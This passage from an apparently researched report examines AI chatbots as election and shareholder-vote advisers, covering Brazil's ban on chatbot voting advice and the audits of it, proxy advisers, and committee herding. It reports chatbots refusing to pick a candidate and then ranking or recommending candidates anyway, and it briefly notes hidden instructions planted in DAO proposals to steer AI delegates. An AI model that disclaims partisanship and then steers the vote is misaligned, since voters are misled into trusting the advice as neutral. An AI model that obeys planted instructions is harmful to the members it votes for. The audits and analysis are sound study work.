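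Instructions alone seem to help less. The Dutch voting aid Keus.nl, which recommended parties that weren't standing, ran on Claude. In a written answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government said such systems remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. It attributed this to a lack of validated election information and local party programmes, which instructions can't supply.

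Facts about how to vote should be the easiest to get right, because election offices publish them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, before the US midterms. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

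Such mistakes can favour a side without anyone recommending it. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for postal ballots in the reservoir town, and older residents vote by post and tend to oppose the bond, the No side loses votes. But the gap between the chatbots' error rates means that many of these errors weren't shared. If both answered the same questions, ChatGPT was wrong on at most about a third of the questions Claude got wrong. Checking a deadline with a second assistant would therefore have caught most of Claude's errors, and checking the election office's website should catch nearly all of them.

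## Brazil's ban on voting advice and whether chatbots obeyed it

If assistants from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, a government could forbid all of them to recommend a candidate. Brazil did this for its October 2026 general election, and several groups of researchers asked chatbots during the campaign whom to vote for. The chatbots usually declined to say, but most then listed the candidates in some order, which the Brazilian rule also forbids.

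### What the rule forbids

Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), runs the country's elections and also writes the campaign rules for them. On 2 March 2026 its seven judges unanimously approved Resolution 23.755, which adds paragraph 1-C to article 28 of the existing rules. Under this paragraph, companies that offer AI systems may not do the following, even if the user asks:

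- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly

The aim was to keep algorithms out of voters' decisions. The same paragraph bans AI-made sexual images of candidates and advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

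Of the five answers a resident might get about the reservoir, this wording clearly allows voting logistics and bans endorsements. It also bans matched recommendations, because a user who describes their views and asks for the closest candidate is still asking for a suggestion. It is less clear whether it allows summaries and claim checks. If a candidate for governor says crime has doubled and official figures show it has fallen, a chatbot that points this out has arguably disfavoured the candidate indirectly, and the paragraph has no exception for accurate information. The court also wrote the paragraph with candidates and parties in mind, so it is unclear whether a chatbot could recommend Yes in a local referendum.

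Three Brazilian organisations that work on digital rights and information welcome the ban in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026). They and a fourth organisation, InternetLab, had asked the court for rules of this kind. The three share the worry that nobody else can check advice given in private, and they cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians had used chatbots as a source of information.

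### Compliance plans and the court's powers

Enforcement relies heavily on plans that the companies write themselves. The resolution requires internet companies to explain how they will meet their duties, with deadlines and measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues approved of the idea but found that the text didn't clearly oblige companies to publish their plans, which could make the plans a formality. They added that it seemed to require plans only from companies that sold election advertising.

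The TSE (2026) closed most of both gaps with an order of 27 July that set out who must file a plan and what it must contain. Generative AI services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil had to file by 16 August, whether or not they sold advertising. For a chatbot, the plan had to describe the safeguards that stop it from giving opinions on candidates or recommending a vote. It also had to explain how the company blocks attempts to get around those safeguards and how often it tests them.

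Companies must publish an outline of each measure and an overall indicator of its results, but the detailed results of the safeguard tests go only to the court. A voter can learn that a company tests its chatbot, but not which questions got it to name a candidate. One reason for the secrecy is that publishing a list of successful tricks would help people repeat them.

The court can order changes to a plan or carry out a technical audit. Under the order, a company's own statement isn't enough to prove compliance. If a company files nothing, the court can name the company on the court's website, demand the data directly and bar it from selling election advertising. Parties and candidates can also take a company to court.

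These powers look weaker when applied to a chatbot. The order sets no fine for recommending a candidate, and the advertising bar would not affect OpenAI, which already bans political advertising on ChatGPT. It would matter more to Meta, which sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Companies also had at least ten working days to answer each request from the court, so the seven weeks between the filing deadline and the first round of voting on 4 October left time for only about three exchanges.

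### Seven chatbots before and after the rule

The most detailed published audit is *Boca de IA* (2026), by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro. The institute opened a new free account on each of seven chatbots and started a new conversation for each question. It asked whom to vote for as president, who was the best candidate for governor of a given state, and which presidential candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. It ran the first round of tests in March, before the court published the rule, and the second in May.

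The table shows the share of each chatbot's answers that contained ranking, as ITS Rio defines it. The July figures come from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026), a news report on the fourth round.

| Chatbot | March (before the rule) | May | July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
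| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

These numbers are poor evidence that the ban backfired. The May percentages are consistent with eleven answers per chatbot, so one answer moves a chatbot's score by nine points. The seven chatbots gave rankings in roughly 51 of 77 answers in March and 60 of 77 in May. Meta AI's count rose from zero to eleven. It had blocked election questions in March, but in early April Meta replaced the Llama model behind it with a new one, Muse Spark, and the chatbot began to answer them. The average for the other six fell slightly, from 77% to 74%.

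Part of the later rise comes from a change in the questions. In July, ITS Rio asked about the governor's race in every state, not just five. Chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of answers about governors, compared with 81% of answers about the presidency. With May's mix of questions, the July average would have been about 86%.

Companies also update their models often, for reasons unrelated to Brazil. DeepSeek's share halved between March and May and then more than doubled by July, while the rule stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the ban, researchers would need to ask the same chatbots similar questions about an election in a country without such a ban. If ranking had risen from 66% to 90% in answers about that country, but only from 66% to 78% in answers about Brazil, the ban would seem to have limited the increase.

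The audits do show that chatbots were still ranking candidates four months into the ban. Even Perplexity, which ranked candidates least often in July, did so in three-quarters of its answers.

More encouragingly, the share of answers that mentioned an official source, such as the electoral court, rose from 12% in March to 30% in May. For Gemini it rose from 8% to 58%, mostly because it began ending its answers by referring users to the court's website, though usually below a ranking. The same doubts about cause apply to these increases.

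### A list, a comparison and a recommendation

ITS Rio defined a ranking as any ordering of candidates, whatever the criterion, because no Brazilian court had yet settled how to interpret the rule. According to Terra, the definition also covers answers that highlight one candidate or mention only a few without explaining the choice. The 90% figure therefore combines replies that most people would judge very differently.

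The replies from May show the range. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, DeepSeek apologised, said it couldn't recommend anyone and suggested the electoral court's website. Claude said that it would be wrong for it to pick the best presidential candidate, then went through the main names with their poll results, starting with President Lula. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the "strongest name" for governor of São Paulo, partly because a betting market gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. The question had been who was best, not who was likely to win. (Brazil had banned betting contracts of this kind on elections a month earlier.)

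Grok went furthest in giving voting advice. When asked which presidential candidate was best on crime, it gave a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor, saying he had the best proven record of reducing violence at state level. It suggested Flávio Bolsonaro for voters who wanted tougher national measures.

A narrow reading of the rule, on which an answer breaks it only by steering the user towards a candidate, would sort these replies quite differently from ITS Rio's:

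| Reply to "Who is the best candidate?" | Advice on a narrow reading? | Ranking as ITS Rio defines it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declines and gives the court's website | No | No |
| Lists every candidate in random order, with equal detail | No | Unclear |
| Lists the leading candidates in poll order | No | Yes |
| Calls one candidate the strongest, citing betting odds | Arguably | Yes |
| Says one candidate has the best record on crime | Yes | Yes |

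It is unclear whether "whatever the criterion" includes random or alphabetical order. If it does, a chatbot can't list the candidates at all without breaking the rule, because every list has an order.

Just before the vote, a study by FGV, a Brazilian university, found that the chatbots avoided recommending candidates but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro*). Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. That is plausible, because although alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, there were other ordinary reasons to put Lula first. He was the sitting president, he led most first-round polls, and his party has the lower ballot number.

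Still, listing candidates in a consistent order can favour one of them unintentionally, as it did on Ohio's ballots. The effect was probably smaller for two politicians whom nearly every Brazilian had heard of, but could be larger for little-known state assembly candidates. Random order would even this out, and an auditor could check it by counting. It would therefore suit a rule much better than "indirect favouring", which two careful auditors could easily judge differently.

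### Chatbots that decline and then advise

Tests from August to October gave conflicting results on whether chatbots went beyond ordering candidates' names. FGV found that they avoided recommendations. But *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports a study by the campaign group Eko, which found that chatbots gave wrong information about the election, personalised their answers and sometimes suggested candidates. The newspaper's own test found differences between the platforms. A month later, The Brazilian Report summarised the pattern in the title *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026).

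One possible explanation is how long the testers kept asking. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1,679 conversations, containing 18,360 answers, in which the tools did suggest candidates. That is about eleven answers per conversation, whereas ITS Rio started a new conversation for every question. A chatbot that declines at first may name a candidate once the user has described their views or asked again.

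In Liberties' test before Hungary's 2026 election, the chatbots also declined to give voting advice and then gave it. Claude did much the same for Mia Taylor in Los Angeles. Such a refusal does little to satisfy the Brazilian rule, because the ban applies however often the user asks. An opening refusal may even make the advice more persuasive, because a voter who has just read that a chatbot won't take sides could reasonably assume that whatever follows is neutral.

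ITS Rio noticed a milder form of this in Claude's July answers. Whenever a user asked for the best candidate, Claude first said it would not give an opinion, then gave an overview that ranked the candidates. A company that tested only for the refusal would have given Claude a perfect score, even though ITS Rio found ranking in every answer.

According to The Brazilian Report, the electoral court saw little reason to worry, and chatbots mostly got the facts about the election right. Federal prosecutors added ITS Rio's May audit to the file of one of their proceedings. Companies have until 19 December 2026 to report on how they carried out their plans, which will give the court more information.

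The Brazilian Report found that chatbots also cast doubt on Brazil's electronic voting machines, which may have been a more serious problem than the rankings. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) reports that InternetLab found AI platforms had reinforced distrust of the electoral system. InternetLab wasn't disinterested, since it had campaigned for the ban, but its finding agrees with The Brazilian Report's.

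Doubts about voting machines are associated with one political side in Brazil. The court barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 after he attacked the voting system to foreign ambassadors, and his son Flávio was a leading candidate in 2026. A chatbot could obey a ban on recommendations and still repeat one side's argument about whether to trust the count.

### What a strict reading takes away

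Brazilians vote on the same day for a president, a governor, senators, a federal deputy and a state deputy. In São Paulo, more than a thousand people may run for federal deputy. No chatbot can usefully describe them all, and any shorter list puts some candidates ahead of the rest. Under a strict reading of the rule, a chatbot could do little more than send voters to the court's complete register. Voters would therefore lose the most help in the contests where they say they most want it.

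A strict reading of the rule would also deny voters information they need. Someone who wants to keep one candidate out of the run-off has to know who is ahead, but polls listed from first to last are a ranking. Someone who cares most about crime needs to compare the candidates' records. If a chatbot gave the murder rate before and after each former governor's time in office, without comment, readers would see at once who came out best. If this counts as favouring a candidate, the rule forbids an accurate answer to a reasonable question.

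The strict reading does protect some people. In May, ITS Rio found that few chatbots mentioned candidates with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. A voter who might have liked them would not have learned that they were running. In a presidential race with a dozen names, requiring chatbots to list every candidate would fix this and still keep the answer short enough to read.

A more workable rule would treat lists, comparisons and recommendations separately. When listing candidates, a chatbot would have to include all of them or explain how it chose the ones it named, and put them in random order unless the user asked for another. When comparing candidates, it would have to use a criterion the user had chosen, apply it to all the relevant candidates and give its sources. The ban would cover only recommendations. Some cases would still be difficult. If a user asked for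 a comparison on "honesty", for example, the chatbot would have to decide what counts as evidence of it. But an auditor could check most answers without guessing whether they indirectly favoured a candidate.

Even a clear rule needs tests that outsiders can repeat. In August, *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) pointed out that Brazil had the ban but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio has since built part of what such tests would need, a daily collection of chatbots' answers about the presidential race and every race for governor. Researchers, journalists and public institutions can request access. Because the answers are collected daily, they could see whether a chatbot's behaviour changed when its company filed a compliance plan or released a new model.

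ITS Rio collects the archive's answers through the interface that software developers use, which can behave differently from the app on a voter's phone. Its earlier audits used new accounts, so they couldn't show what a chatbot tells someone who has revealed their politics over months of conversation. An auditor could get closer to real use by creating accounts with invented histories and continuing to ask after the first refusal. Reporting separate shares for answers that rank, compare and recommend would also help, because the court can't tell from a single figure of 90% whether to worry about Grok's advice on crime or Claude's list of names.

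## Votes in companies and committees

Brazil's ban covers candidates and parties, so a company board in São Paulo can still ask ChatGPT whether to approve a merger. Few people would object to that, because the directors are supposed to share a goal and may eventually find out whether the advice was good.

Suppose the five-member water committee in the reservoir town must choose between two pumps. Every member wants the one that breaks down less often, so an assistant that recommends a pump isn't choosing anybody's values for them. After three years, the repair bills will give a fair idea of whether the recommendation was right. The committee also picks its own assistant, and can keep a record of the advice and stop asking if it turns out badly.

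A committee is much easier to mislead than an electorate, because an assistant that persuades three people can decide the vote. Committee members also tend to read the same briefing papers. If a clerk used an assistant to write those papers and members ask the same assistant to check them, it may well confirm its own mistakes.

Many committee questions are harder to settle than the one about the pump. Nobody sees how a company would have done without the merger it approved, and shareholders can disagree about how much profit to give up for cleaner factories. On questions like these, advice raises much the same problems as it does in an election.

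### Proxy advisers

Large investors have relied on shared advisers for decades. A pension fund or index fund may own shares in thousands of companies, each of which holds an annual vote on its directors, its executives' pay and other proposals. Most funds can't study all of these, so they pay a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the proposals and recommends how to vote. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covers about 40,000 meetings around the world. ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market between them, according to Carlton Fields' *What Part Will the SEC Play in Proxy Adviser Drama?*

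Investors often accept proxy advisers' recommendations without looking at them. In a January 2026 speech, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, said that many investment managers make the adviser's recommendation their default vote. They can override it, but that takes effort. Assistants don't cast anybody's vote by default, so proxy advisers probably influence their clients' votes more than ChatGPT influences voters.

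It is hard to tell how many votes a recommendation changes. If ISS opposes a pay package and many shareholders vote against it, they may have followed ISS, or they may have voted that way because the package was bad. In a letter to the SEC enclosing their 2016 article, Malenko and Shen (2018) separate the two explanations using a rule that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011 to say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executives' pay. ISS first compared a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the medians for its industry. If both were below the median, ISS examined the company's pay practices more closely.

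A company just below the cutoff is hardly different from one just above it. But the chance of a negative recommendation was 25% just below and 10% just above. The effect of a recommendation is then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{drop in support at the cutoff}}{\text{rise in the chance of a negative recommendation}}$$

Malenko and Shen report that a negative recommendation from ISS lowered support by 25 percentage points. This estimate comes from dividing a drop of about 3.75 points in average support by a rise of 0.15.

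The result held up well in several checks. In 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, support no longer changed at the cutoff. It also did not change there in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were alike in other respects, including how they paid their chief executives. Strictly, the estimate applies only to say-on-pay votes at companies near the cutoff in those two years, although simpler comparisons gave similar figures for other companies and later years. A negative recommendation from Glass Lewis has a smaller effect, about 13 points on average.

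A 25-point shift is far larger than most effects of newspaper endorsements. By the formula used earlier for large electorates, if a quarter of votes follow one adviser, the remaining votes have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the majority to be right when the adviser is wrong. Say-on-pay votes aren't binding, but companies often change their pay practices when opposition exceeds 20%, so ISS can influence pay even when shareholders approve the package.

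Malenko and Shen don't judge whether this influence is good or bad, but they found it was stronger at companies with many institutional investors that had small stakes or traded often. These investors have the least reason to do their own research. ISS's recommendations also seemed unrelated to what large long-term shareholders had learned from their own research. That independence would make ISS's advice valuable as one opinion among several, but it would also make it more worrying that a quarter of the votes follow that advice.

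### How buying advice can crowd out research

The usual defence of proxy advisers is that their clients are sophisticated investors who wouldn't pay for bad advice. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, show why this defence can fail even when the adviser is honest and every shareholder wants the company to do well. In their model:

1. An adviser with some information about a proposal sets a fee for its recommendation.
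2. Each shareholder decides whether to buy the recommendation, pay for their own research, do both, or do neither.
3. Everyone votes, and the majority decides.

A shareholder's vote matters only if the others split evenly. If no one else is doing research, the shareholder learns nothing from an even split about whether the adviser is right, and so buys whichever information is more accurate for its price. This is sensible for each shareholder, but it can be bad for the company when many buy the same adviser's advice, because their errors are then correlated. Shareholders have no reason to take this into account, because the benefit of one shareholder's independent research goes mostly to the others.

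The 2019 paper's main result is that the adviser improves the company's decisions only if its information is precise enough, even if its fee is very low. Malenko and Malenko (2016), in a draft of *Proxy Advisory Firms*, give an example with 35 equal shareholders. A shareholder who does research is right 65% of the time, and the research costs 1.5% of what that shareholder stands to gain or lose. Without an adviser, each shareholder does the research with a probability of 44.5% and otherwise votes at random. The draft's equations then give these results:

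| Adviser | Company decides correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79% |
| Right 80% of the time | 72% |
| Right 90% of the time | 77% |
| Always right | 84% |

The adviser has to be right about 92% of the time before the company is better off with it. This threshold is high partly because, in this range, the adviser makes the most money by charging a high fee and selling to about six of the 35 shareholders. The others vote at random because research is no longer worth the cost. If research cost half as much, more shareholders would do it without an adviser, and even a perfect adviser would make the company's decisions worse.

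An AI assistant costs almost nothing per question, which changes the result. If the recommendation is nearly free, all 35 shareholders use it, nobody does research, and the company is right exactly as often as the adviser. To help, the adviser then has to beat only the 79% accuracy the shareholders achieved without it. But a free adviser that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than any one shareholder's research, so everyone switches to it, and the company's decisions go from 79% correct to 70%.

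Transparency doesn't always help either. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on half of all proposals and 50% of the time on the rest. If shareholders know only its average accuracy of 60%, few rely on it. If a regulator makes the adviser disclose which proposals are in which half, shareholders stop doing their own research on those where it is right 70% of the time and ignore it on the rest. In the 2016 example, that leaves the company worse off overall. Regular audits of assistants, like those Erikson proposes for elections, could have the same effect if a decent score encouraged people to stop checking.

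In the model, this damage doesn't occur if shareholders wouldn't have done any research anyway, because the adviser then crowds nothing out and its advice is better than random votes. That probably describes many small holdings in large funds. For others, Daly suggested not voting instead. Daly thinks funds that trade purely by formula may reasonably decide that voting costs more than it brings their clients.

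Both versions of the model assume that shareholders share a goal. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) instead lets investors differ in how much they care about social aims as well as profit. Competing advisers then fit their advice to the average investor, and the result can differ from what fully informed investors would have chosen. An adviser's business model can also distort its advice. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, an adviser that publishes recommendations but sells the reports behind them can earn more by biasing the recommendations. An AI company whose free answers advertise a paid version might have a similar incentive to bias them.

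### Proxy advice in 2026

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that it would instead rely on its own AI tool, Proxy IQ. Banking Dive's account, based on a memo to clients, is narrower. It says the change applies to votes at US companies and the tool analyses the bank's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings to help make voting decisions. JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside proxy advisers for its US votes.

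If Proxy IQ misreads a pay package, the mistake affects JPMorgan's votes but not those of every ISS client. A dozen large investors with a dozen different tools would be safer than the same investors with one adviser. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and all of these tools would read the same company filings. How much independence the investors gained would therefore depend on whether they added their own research.

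In his speech, Daly gave what he called a "plug" for AI. He imagined an agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting documents, compares them with an investor's stated values, and recommends votes almost for free. He expects shareholders to have these matched recommendations soon. He added that someone has to review the agent's output. However, an investor who bought the agent to avoid reading hundreds of documents may not want to read hundreds of recommendations carefully.

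Glass Lewis is giving up its single set of recommendations. It announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would offer several perspectives and leave clients to choose, after Republicans had criticised its positions on diversity and the environment (The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025) carried the news). On 26 August 2026 it sent clients a proposal with four perspectives, which Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026) summarises:

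- Business Fundamentals is flexible about governance standards if the company has rewarded its shareholders well.
- Foundational Governance treats core governance standards as essential.
- Global Stewardship adds close scrutiny of sustainability risks that could affect the company's finances.
- Sustainability Focused looks at sustainability risks most broadly.

The plan isn't final. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework* notes that Glass Lewis still intends to collect clients' views. The firm has already dropped two perspectives it was considering in 2025, one aligned with management and one for activist owners. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) reports that the single recommendations will end in the autumn of 2027.

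With the four perspectives, Glass Lewis moves from something like endorsing a vote to something like matching it to the client's views. Suppose a company whose shares have doubled wants to re-elect a director who misses half its board meetings. A client who chose Business Fundamentals might get a "for", and one who chose Foundational Governance an "against". This should stop one firm's values from shifting a large block of votes, but it does less about factual errors. If Glass Lewis's researchers confuse this director with another of the same name, all four recommendations could be wrong together. In September 2026, Glass Lewis agreed to combine with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI tools (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

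ISS has tried the middle position. By October 2025 it had launched research services without voting recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025). The number of clients who choose them over the ordinary service would help show how much professional voters want recommendations.

### What the US government has done

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for reviews of proxy advisers but didn't ban their recommendations. He told the SEC to consider whether the firms should register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest, and to examine whether investment managers breach their duty to clients when they follow advice on diversity or environmental matters. The Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general are to review state antitrust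 investigations into the firms, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*.

Under US law, investors who act together and jointly own more than 5% of a company can count as a single group, which has to disclose its holdings. Trump asked the SEC to consider when investors' use of the same adviser makes them such a group. If the SEC decided that shared advice could be enough, investors whose votes matched because they followed the same adviser could face legal consequences even if they never spoke to each other. The same question might then arise for investors who all followed the same AI tool.

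The government has less room to act than the order suggests. A federal appeals court has ruled that the SEC hadn't shown that proxy advisers "solicit" votes in the legal sense, so the rules on soliciting shareholders' votes don't apply to them (Freshfields, *Proxy advisors under pressure*). Texas's law on proxy advisers is being challenged in court, and Florida has sued both firms (Gibson Dunn, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals*). The Justice Department has since withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* treats the withdrawal as a warning. In late July 2026, Daly was still inviting investment managers to discuss their voting practices with the SEC (Dechert, *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*, 2026).

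Much of this pressure is about the content of the advice rather than its reach. Republican officials object to recommendations on diversity and climate, and they might have left alone an adviser with the same market share but different politics. A government that can pressure two proxy advisers over their politics could do the same to a few AI companies. This is a reason to prefer rules about how advice reaches voters over rules about its content.

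### Voting one by one and all at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how its expert committees vote without restricting what anyone could tell them. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether, for example, a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It doesn't have to follow their answer but usually does. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. The FDA worried that early votes were influencing later ones, so it had members vote simultaneously. Each member then announces their vote and explains it, so the public still learns how each member voted.

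Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied these votes in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018). Experts who hear the same evidence often agree without copying anyone, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members would vote on their own information and used it to estimate how often later voters followed earlier ones instead. They found herding under the old procedure. Many members were willing to follow earlier votes if those were one-sided enough, but herding changed a much smaller share of votes because most members agreed with the earlier votes anyway.

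These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and committees were not randomly assigned to one procedure or the other. Simply comparing votes before and after 2007 would be no more reliable, because the drugs were different and the rules on members' conflicts of interest became stricter at about the same time.

Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised test at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2023). ICML reviewers score a paper and then discuss it, and a senior reviewer decides whether to accept it. The test covered about 1,500 papers on which reviewers disagreed. The researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. If people followed the first speaker,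 the first half should have had more acceptances, but there was no significant difference.

A difference in procedure may explain why the two findings differ. ICML's reviewers had each written a review and given a score before the discussion began. FDA members had formed impressions during a long public meeting, but a member who voted tenth heard nine other votes before committing to one. Writing down their own opinions first may have protected the reviewers from influence. The ICML test can't prove this, because it had no group that skipped the written reviews. Reviewers could also read each other's reviews before the discussion, so the opening comment may have added little.

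### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A committee that worries about copying its assistant could therefore change when members see the advice, rather than ask the assistant to keep quiet. For the choice of pump, it could work like this:

1. Members read the suppliers' offers. Each privately writes down a choice, how confident they are and the main reason.
2. The clerk collects the notes, and only then shows everyone the assistant's recommendation with its reasons.
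3. Members discuss the points where they and the assistant disagree.
4. They vote simultaneously, and the clerk keeps both sets of votes.

As in the five-member example, the advice helps most when members have their own views to compare it with. Keeping both sets of votes also lets the committee check how good the assistant's advice is. For example, the advice might change the results of nine votes on pumps, contractors and software over two years. If only three of those choices turned out better than the rejected options probably would have, the committee should probably give the advice less weight.

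Experiments suggest that people who have already given an answer still adjust it when they see advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) had people estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then revise their estimate after seeing identical advice attributed to either an algorithm or other people. On average, they moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. On that pattern, a committee member who guessed that a pump would cost $300 a month to run, and then saw an assistant's figure of $200, would settle on about $255.

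Even experts can be badly misled when they see an AI's answer first. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

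In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions. Participants tried to make meals healthier with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. Participants also liked these designs less. People who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited most, so the members who most need protection may gain the least from such designs.

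*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a more serious drawback. Radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a view first seems to make people stick to it, which helps only if they would otherwise have followed the AI too often. If an assistant is right 98% of the time on some routine question, a committee might do better to look at its advice straight away and save time for harder items.

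The procedure is also easy to evade. A member can ask ChatGPT about the pumps the night before and write down its answer as their own judgement. A member who expects advice may not read the offers at all, as with the crowding out in Malenko and Malenko's model. The clerk could reduce this by asking for reasons as well as votes, or by having the assistant advise on only some items, chosen at random after members have submitted their notes. Members should also keep their notes from the assistant, since it may simply agree with the views it finds there.

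Nobody can make a million voters write down their views before they open a chatbot, but an assistant could ask the resident of the reservoir town what they think of the bond, and why, before offering a view. That might lead some people to think first, though it carries the same risk of flattery.

### AI delegates in online organisations

Some online groups are considering AI that casts votes itself. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people vote on matters such as spending shared funds, usually with digital tokens that work somewhat like shares. Turnout on most proposals is low, and many members hand their voting power to a delegate. In 2025, the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, was developing AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote on their behalf.

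Agostino Capponi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on past votes in *DAO-AI*. Their AI voter read more than 3,000 proposals from large DAOs, along with earlier discussions, and chose a position on each. Its choices usually matched the actual results, which is reassuring for anyone who fears erratic votes. But the majority can be wrong, and a delegate that only predicts the majority adds no information to the count. The AI's choices also had no effect on these votes, so nobody had a reason to manipulate it. With real money at stake, someone could hide instructions for AI delegates in a proposal.

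An AI delegate votes without a person first deciding whether to agree. About a quarter of votes moved with ISS's recommendations, but all the tokens assigned to an AI delegate follow its decision unless a member steps in. If thousands of members each had a personal delegate running on the same model, the delegates could all misread a budget in the same way, even in a DAO that hides votes until the count. A DAO could let AI delegates vote on routine payments but require members to vote on large ones themselves, and delay those payments so that someone has time to read the budget.
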